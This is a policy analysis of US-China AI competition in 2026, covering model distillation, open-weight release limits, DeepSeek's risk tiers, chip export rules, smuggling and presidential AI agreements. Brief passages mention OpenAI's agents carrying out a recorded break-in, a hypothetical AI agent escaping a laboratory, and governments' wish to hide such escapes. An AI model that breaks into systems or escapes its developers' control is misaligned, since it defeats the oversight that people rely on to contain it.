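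People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models' abilities. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The number of exchanges can't settle the question because it measures what a lab collected, not what its model learned. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total, so either it used those exchanges very efficiently or its models gained most of their ability in other ways.

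### Accusations and replies

CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot about Anthropic's accusation, but its report, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), included no reply from any of them. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On September 8, three US security agencies said that the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

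In July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the distillation charges baseless and pointed out that some Chinese models appeared very soon after their American rivals. It added that many American companies distill Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). That last claim has some support, since Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its own model. In September the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

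The two sides were a little closer in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to tell ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection, which suggests that a clear rule might change what at least some of them do.

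### Chinese developers hold back

Ding and Anderson describe how several Chinese companies became more careful about what they published in autumn 2026. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, so users can't download the full version. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, much as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would become great enough to do real harm.

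The Chinese government was also moving toward restrictions. The Commerce Ministry's October draft would require licenses to export the weights of the largest models and prohibit some exports outright. Ding and Anderson describe a planned ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. The prohibited list also covers models trained on the most sensitive national data and agents that serve defense or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. The ministry's spokesperson cited a concern that an American official could also have raised, that non-state actors might get hold of AI that writes and modifies malicious code.

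The draft may place few limits on ordinary open-weight models. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's promise of automatic licenses for work on open-source AI, which let an export go ahead once the company registers it. If officials apply this generously, a company like Moonshot would register its model and publish as before. The ministry would still learn about models before their release, and it could refuse a later one without writing a new rule.

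Webster wrote in August that Beijing could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, so it must have judged the risk of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change its mind, since people in China already communicate under heavy surveillance, but he thought cyber threats to China's own interests might. The October draft fits that guess quite well.

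### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

On December 3 DeepSeek published a policy on when it will let the public download a model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in July that open source was an unshakeable principle and that even the strongest models would be open, according to *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. The policy keeps openness as the normal practice but allows exceptions.

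DeepSeek will assess each model for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, for harmful manipulation of people and for loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open models. DeepSeek can publish it after standard checks.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best open models but trails the leading closed ones. It needs a further assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may release it in stages.
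- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek must document a margin of safety before it publishes the weights. Otherwise it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities.

Permission to offer a model on DeepSeek's own servers does not cover releasing it for download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will test candidates for download with its online service's filters switched off, because the downloaded file doesn't include them. This is better than the industry's recent practice. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for 3.6% of them, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

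However, the levels have a weakness because they compare a model with its competitors and not with a fixed amount of danger. If Moonshot publishes something stronger, DeepSeek's L2 model drops to L1, and DeepSeek can release it after routine checks. If OpenAI releases a better closed model, an L3 model can drop to L2. Each careless release by a competitor therefore loosens the rules for DeepSeek, although its own model is as dangerous as before. Since Chinese models usually trail the closed frontier by some months, most of DeepSeek's will probably never reach L3. More of them would face the strictest test if the American companies slowed down.

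### Parallel control without a treaty

By December 2026, leading developers in both countries were keeping some of their models' strongest cyber capabilities from the public, though no agreement required it. That counts against the claim that restrictions on access can't survive without a treaty. In theory, each company should have dropped its restrictions once it saw that its rivals would supply the same capabilities anyway.

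The parallel is loose, though, because American companies mostly restrict hosted models, while Chinese ones have begun to restrict what they publish. The United States has no rule against publishing weights, and Amazon released its open-weight Ergo at the start of December. Motives are also mixed. Alibaba had a commercial reason to keep its weights private, whether or not it feared hackers, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for access to it. A restriction with commercial motives will end if publishing becomes more profitable again.

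All of these measures are easy to undo.

| Measure | Who could undo it | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's unpublished flagship weights | Alibaba | Uploading the files |
| Reduced cyber ability in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tencent and Moonshot, or anyone with the weights and enough chips | More training |
| DeepSeek's conditions | DeepSeek | A committee's approval or a new policy |
| The Chinese draft | The Commerce Ministry | Dropping it, or licensing everything |
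| The American order of June 12 | The commerce secretary | One letter, sent after 18 days |

A company can publish a withheld model at any time but cannot then withdraw it. If nine developers are careful and a tenth is careless, the result is therefore much the same as if all ten were careless, only a few months later. Developers can delay a capability's spread by each holding back without a treaty, and they have done so. But this can't reliably keep a capability scarce for years, because every capable developer would have to hold back every time.

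Under a treaty, each government could also promise to stop its own companies from publishing models above some level of danger, and to warn the other side before changing its rules. This would improve on what already exists for cyber skills, where the useful delay is a matter of months, and would be close to essential for guarding against biological weapons.

### Whom withholding delays

A restriction meant to hold back attackers also holds back hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers who can't get on the list of trusted partners. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a model to compare the effects on both groups.

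Commey's analysis has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies, can steal the AI model, distill it or find an equivalent. Defenders can also look for an equivalent, while opportunistic attackers use only what is easy to get. If the model isn't released, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per year of finding a substitute. Under Commey's starting values, the average wait is 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

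If a developer publishes now, the ability this adds for a group t years later is

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the group's rate of finding substitutes (one divided by the average wait). The exponential is the chance that the group would still have had nothing. After one year it is 0.39 for the adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders. So if the model is equally useful to both, publication helps the defenders more, simply because more of them would still have been waiting. Opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever have found a substitute, gain nearly the full q. This is the main cost of publishing.

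A developer can also give the model to chosen defenders first and publish it later. That gives them a head start only if they finish their repairs before the adversaries find a substitute and before the publication date. The chance of this is

(μ / (μ + λ)) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is now the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the window in years. Commey's starting values have defenders finishing in about five months on average. With a one-year window, the chance of success is then 70%. If the adversaries also needed only five months on average, which is nearer to the recent lag of open models in cyber ability, it would fall to about 51%. If defenders took two years and adversaries three months, it would be 11%, and making the window longer would barely help.

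Commey then scores four policies on total welfare, which includes everyday benefits as well as harm, and repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. A wider set of assumptions changes the results a good deal.

| Policy | Score with starting values | Best policy, main set | Best policy, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen defenders first, then publication | −1.07 | 31% | 24% |
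| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Immediate publication with few restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

The percentages count combinations of assumptions and do not measure how likely each is to be true. Commey chose the values to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. The starting values give safeguarded publication more than four times the everyday benefit of controlled access, which accounts for some of its success. Controlled access is best in 31.5% of cases when the benefits of openness are in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5% when they are in the highest quarter. Opportunistic misuse has an even larger effect, with controlled access best in 2.5% of cases when such misuse is low and in 38.2% when it is high.

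The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently, which fits 2026 particularly badly because both groups got the same substitute on the same day when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. After that, the outcome depends on which group puts it to use sooner. Commey tests a similar case, in which both groups receive published weights together but take different times to use them. Immediate publication with safeguards then beats giving defenders early access only if the defenders are quicker than the sophisticated adversaries. A ransomware crew is usually quicker than a hospital, so for cyber skills this favors giving chosen defenders a head start.

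The analytical model is most useful as a source of questions for developers. Before withholding an AI model to "buy time", a developer should be able to say which attackers it expects to delay, by how many months, and how many of the people who need protection are on its access list. Withholding does not delay a foreign intelligence agency that already has an equivalent model, and in that case it only harms defenders.

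### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights, including the signatories of the public statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, think restrictions of this kind do more harm than good, partly for commercial reasons. When Meta published its Llama models, it argued that businesses want to adapt a model to their own work, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. It said developers could run its largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, nearly 200 American startups have urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models because losing it would make them less competitive.

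Publishing models affects national leadership because people tend to build on whatever they can download. Webster points out that companies using Alibaba's open Qwen models may later buy more from Chinese cloud services and may come to view China more favorably. If American developers published no models, a company in Nairobi or Jakarta that wanted its own copy of a strong model would take a Chinese one. An American ban on publishing would then change whose models the world uses but do little to reduce their danger.

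The strongest argument for openness came in June, when customers all over the world lost Fable 5 in one evening because of an order their own governments had no part in. Nobody can cut customers off in this way from a model that runs on their own servers. The US government has the same worry about its own suppliers. Commey describes a national-security memorandum from June 2026 that requires agencies to make sure no vendor can unilaterally disable or alter the systems they depend on.

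Openness also helps in emergencies. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model in reserve for work those models refuse. It did not conclude that every model should be open, and the reserve model does not have to be one that anyone can download. A developer could supply it privately to incident responders, or give them an emergency mode that checks their identity and logs every request.

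Most of these benefits don't depend on having the newest model or its most dangerous skills. A business that wants privacy, low costs and the freedom to switch suppliers gets nearly all of that from an open model that is six months old and was never trained to write exploits. Giving defenders exclusive access for a few months therefore does little harm to such a business. The argument for openness is much stronger against a permanent ban, or against restricting whole families of models because a few of them are good at hacking.

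A developer can make a temporary restriction easier to defend by saying in advance what would end it. Commey suggests tying the release to work that others can check, such as tested fixes, the number of important open-source projects covered and help for organizations that could not manage alone. New foreign weights of the same quality or a failure to deliver the promised fixes should prompt a review. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether the restriction is giving defenders a head start or just favoring certain customers.

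## Restricting chips without the rival's consent

Refusing to sell chips may delay a rival by years, while holding back a model delays it by only a few months. This is because a country without a supplier has to build its own chip industry, which takes much longer than matching or downloading a model.

A country denied chips has few other suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so a buyer on that scale shows up in sales records, customs data and electricity use. American export rules also still apply once the chips are abroad. For example, a Malaysian company that owns advanced Nvidia chips needs the US government's permission to pass them on to a Chinese buyer.

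### What China may buy and rent

The United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia may send China no more than half as many chips as it ships to American customers, and the sales must not use production capacity those customers need. The chips must pass through the United States for testing, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent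 says*.

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but it is far from obsolete. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented computing clusters ran mainly on chips from the H200's generation.

Until November, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that let Tencent use 15,000 Nvidia B200s, a newer chip than the H200, through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asian data centers. Moonshot most likely trained part of Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to a White House official cited by the historian Chris Miller in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*.

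On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing speed. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit also covers companies from Russia, Iran and about 20 other places.

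Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains how the department tried to close the obvious ways around the limit. Linked data centers count as one, and the limit also covers computing for an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data center will not provide enough information about its customers, the department presumes that the supplier knew. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

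A cluster just under the limit would be too small for a frontier training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If training used 40% of that capacity, 750 H100s would need about two years to reach 2×10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest Chinese runs. But a company could rent many small, unlinked clusters to serve its customers or run experiments.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The department cannot take back installed chips, but it can block an operator that ignores the rule from buying more. This is a serious penalty because existing chips soon fall behind newer ones. Officials will review applications case by case, and lenient ones could approve most of them, so the rule is not a ban.

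The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies there are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Factories, too, need a license to hand over certain advanced chips, unless the department has approved the designer or the designer qualifies by its location. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to place orders in Taiwan through a front company.

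The department licenses the chips rather than the rental, so it avoids the legal doubt about remote access that affected its June order against Anthropic. However, the rule seems to leave out Chinese customers of data centers inside the United States, where the chips never cross a border. The Carnegie Endowment thought such rentals were probably happening, but less often than abroad because American agencies can monitor them more easily. The remote-access bill before Congress, which Asia Times reports the House passed in January, might cover these rentals.

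### What the allies undertook

The ten countries behind the San Francisco Declaration signed it on November 15, the day before the rule came out. They are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text, which is short and mild. The signatories agree on two things that need protection:

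- **Sensitive technologies:** goods, software, knowledge and means of production whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage.
- **Critical infrastructure:** the ports, power supplies, networks and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend.

They call protecting these "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. They do not promise to copy American license rules, to refuse any particular sale or to prosecute smugglers, and the text doesn't mention China.

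Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, were not among the ten signatories. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. Taiwan does belong to Pax Silica, the wider American-led initiative behind the declaration. Critics call Pax Silica non-binding and unfocused (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

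Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel all signed the declaration, but the US government evidently did not think that was enough. The next day's rule put Singapore on the list of risky destinations and required licenses for the United Arab Emirates, except in deals between preapproved companies. It also disrupted business for Israeli chip designers that the department had not already approved.

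The United States can write such rules alone, but it needs help to enforce them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in a syndicated story republished by NDTV that restricting rentals would mean monitoring data centers across Southeast Asia and in Japan. Malaysia, which did not sign, said in November that its data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That requirement may help enforcement more than Singapore's signature does.

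### How much compute China has

Nobody publishes a count of China's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the number in two ways. One writer tried to count every chip that China had obtained by any means, while another, Nick Corvino, worked backward from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only set wide limits on the number of rented chips, because cloud companies do not share the figures. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports what Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July about legal purchases.

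The table measures some of these amounts in H100-equivalents, each of which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Quantity | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in China | About 2.8 million H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter |
| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| American cloud computing that China may rent | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* |
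| Rented share of Chinese tech companies' compute | A fifth in 2026, perhaps a third in 2027 | Unnamed analysts cited by Miller, who favors the controls |
| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | An analysis cited by Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers |
| H200s delivered by July | A "very small quantity" | Kessler, who runs the licensing |
| H200s and similar chips sold, August to October | $2.4 billion | Nvidia, which wants to sell more |

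ChinaTalk's two writers compared their numbers only after both had finished, and the results were nearly identical. Corvino admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Epoch AI's figures give a somewhat lower total of about 2 million, since China has roughly a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. If the 2.8 million excludes rented chips, and rented chips make up one-fifth of the combined total, they would add about 700,000, close to the bottom of the wide range for rentals.

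Beijing has limited purchases of the H200. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and the American licenses are thought to allow each up to 100,000 chips. But China required its own import licenses, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so these chips have about as much computing power as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

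The 600,000 figure may be too high. Even if all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion had come from those chips, that would be only $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales or there were fewer than 600,000. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

### Smuggling and how it shows

The low end of the smuggling estimate comes from documented cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 chips in indictments and press investigations, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. The true number is probably higher, because these are only the cases that came to light.

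Customs records can reveal smuggling too. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Clerical mistakes could explain part of such a gap, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to say there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On November 30, the company tightened its checks after a scandal involving an executive at a customer under investigation for smuggling. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must now use a tool that verifies where their chips are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, a small part of the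 world's stock. Such tracking could also help inspectors check compliance with a treaty, but ordinary export controls need it first.

### Whether a ban creates a competitor

Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to build its own chip industry, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. He has an obvious interest in selling there, having called China a $50 billion market. Amodei replies that China will build its own industry anyway and that sales only help it in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions.

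So far the evidence favors Amodei. Beijing began its main programs for chip independence years before the American controls, and when Washington offered H200s, Beijing kept most of them out, so the offer was not making China dependent on them. Huawei's production is currently limited mainly by memory supply, not by demand. If it already sells nearly everything it can make, keeping Nvidia out of China does not help it make much more.

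Huang's argument may get stronger with time. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease toward 2030, and extra orders could then pay for extra factories. But Epoch still expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 at the earliest. The clearest sign that the ban was creating a competitor would be a rise in Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, but the forecast Anthropic cites shows that ratio falling in 2027.

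The November rule may cost Nvidia little. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could remove $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data center revenue in 2027, but Nvidia's interim chief executive said it would have no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). The United States gives up little money by refusing China as long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, but it would give up more if demand for AI chips fell.

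### More ability from each chip

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but Chinese models are only about three to five months behind in general ability. If ability depended only on the number of chips, the gap would be roughly two years, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year and so takes a little over two years to grow sevenfold.

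Chinese companies narrow the gap by renting chips abroad, distilling American models and developing efficient training methods of their own. The gap also shrinks because American companies spend much of their compute on serving customers.

Anthropic argues that efficiency multiplies the value of chips and cannot replace them, because researchers need compute to test new methods. As AI does more of the research, a company with more chips should also discover more of the improvements. That is plausible and would make the controls more valuable later. But if it were already happening on a large scale, the lag should be growing, and the measurements show no clear sign of that.

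### Retaliation through rare earths

China can retaliate against the United States for chip controls. In December 2024, in response to wider American chip restrictions, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium. In 2025 it added controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in missiles and drones.

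The pressure led Washington to retreat from three-digit tariffs. According to the syndicated story on NDTV, Xi also used rare earths to stop a proposed rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions. The two countries agreed on a truce in late 2025, and China suspended the newer controls. In September 2026, the Trump administration was still holding back from harsher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. So the United States can restrict chips without China's consent, but fear of retaliation has limited how far it goes.

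After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). A week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban until January 27, 2027. But China kept its general license requirements and its ban on sales to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

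It is too early to say that Beijing has accepted the chip rule. The wider truce expires on January 10, the suspension of the minerals ban on January 27, and the grace period for existing data centers in mid-February. If Beijing means to retaliate, it will have good opportunities in those weeks. Slower approval of mineral licenses would probably be an early sign.

### Leverage or containment

Anthropic wants chip controls to give the United States a lead to negotiate from. Miller mentions a different idea, that renting chips to Chinese companies could have given Washington leverage by making them dependent. Renting gives more leverage than selling because the owner can cut off access and later restore it. But the Trump administration did little with this leverage before it restricted rentals.

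The opposing view is that chip controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China back. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in the story NDTV republished that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls. He said talks on sensitive technical matters require political trust first. Chen Hong, a scholar quoted in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in the state-run Global Times, called the November rule part of a policy of "technological containment".

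Jiang's comment partly supports both views. If Beijing wants the controls removed badly enough to make that a condition, Washington has something to trade. But if Beijing insists on removal before serious talks begin, Washington would have to give up its leverage before using it.

The chip rule came out on a Monday in November, and that Thursday Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. So a major new restriction did not prevent an agreement three days later. But that agreement required neither side to give up chips or slow a training run, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition over AI. It is weak evidence about how such a restriction would affect a deal that required concessions.

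Leverage also depends on whether Beijing believes Washington would ease the controls in return for restraint, and Beijing now has little reason to. Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the lead has to be sustained. Washington cannot trade away controls meant to preserve a lead permanently. In return for the concessions it has made, such as tariff cuts, it has mostly received rare earths and a calmer trade relationship, not limits on AI.

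Washington would gain little by offering the H200, since Beijing has already turned most of them away. Beijing would probably value newer chips, chipmaking machines or rented compute more. Machines would be the riskiest concession because China could keep using them after breaking a deal, whereas Washington could end rentals within days. Washington could offer a fixed amount of rented compute in return for a specific safety commitment. Beijing's answer would show more about how much it values the chips than further statements about containment would.

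## What governments have agreed and what blocks more

Since November 2023, the American and Chinese presidents have reached five agreements about AI, none of which limits what AI either country may develop or who may have it.

| Meeting | What the presidents agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | To hold official talks on AI | What the talks would cover |
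| Peru, November 2024 | That humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons | What else AI may do in a nuclear force |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a dialogue between the two governments | When, and about what |
| Washington, September 2026 | To hold a round of the dialogue by November and set up a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side would report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, that no major military operation will start without a human involved | What counts as major, and what the human has to do |

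### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The Woodside agreement was only a promise to talk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it a "modest deliverable" because neither government had made clear what form the talks would take.

The talks took place in Geneva in 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Americans also complained about the "misuse" of AI, including by China, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese foreign ministry led its side, mainly through its department for North America and Oceania, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI questions. This may partly explain why the discussion turned so quickly to politics.

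In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to limit AI's role in the use of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times says they agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, describes a narrower promise that humans will decide whether to use the weapons. That is closer to what the White House announced at the time. The narrower promise leaves both militaries free to use AI to detect a launch or choose targets. Both countries probably gave up nothing by making it, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest.

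After the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at breaking into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no further commitments. Bessent expected a "protocol" to keep advanced models from hackers and criminal groups, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. That would have been the first joint commitment on access. By late September it was only a possible topic for future talks, along with uncontrollable AI agents and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

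At the September summit in Washington, the two governments set a schedule for the dialogue and added the incident channel, which some people compare to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it. A stolen model, a cyberattack by criminals and an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory are very different events, and a government might badly want to hide the last one. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

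The United States and China did not even agree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both countries would use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence".

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful, but his statement did not commit either government to it. The governments had planned a round of the dialogue for that month, but neither seems to have announced that it took place.

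Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent described their understanding on military AI in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone picking its own target. He also said no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, which might cover little more than the order to attack.

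Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should control military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi, via Xinhua, as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

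A strict version would slow military decisions somewhat by making them wait for a human. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

The presidents plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. China's Commerce Ministry says the American chip rule of November violates understandings between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The ministry was referring to the trade truce, but the same could easily happen with an agreement on AI, because the vaguer an agreement is, the easier it is for each side to accuse the other of breaking it.

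### Agreements among many countries

The first binding treaty on AI was the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties promise to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They may exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defense. The United States signed it under Biden, but China took no part in the negotiations.

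The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. Neither can make rules. According to Xinhua, the panel warned in its latest report that deploying AI quickly, on a large scale and without controls would carry great risks. When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance.

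China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization went from a proposal to a signed agreement the same month. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, and the news site Arab48 adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries. The United States did not join. Members commit to cooperation and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi called the organization an answer to the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Members other than China build hardly any frontier AI, so they could do little to slow its development, but they could give China useful support when it argues about the rules elsewhere.

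The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on the technology. In Seoul in 2024, leading companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration and the United States refused. A fourth summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026.

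None of these forums both includes the two leading countries and has the power to impose limits. An agreement on frontier AI therefore depends mainly on the United States and China, which face at least six obstacles to reaching one.

### Distrust of the other side's motives

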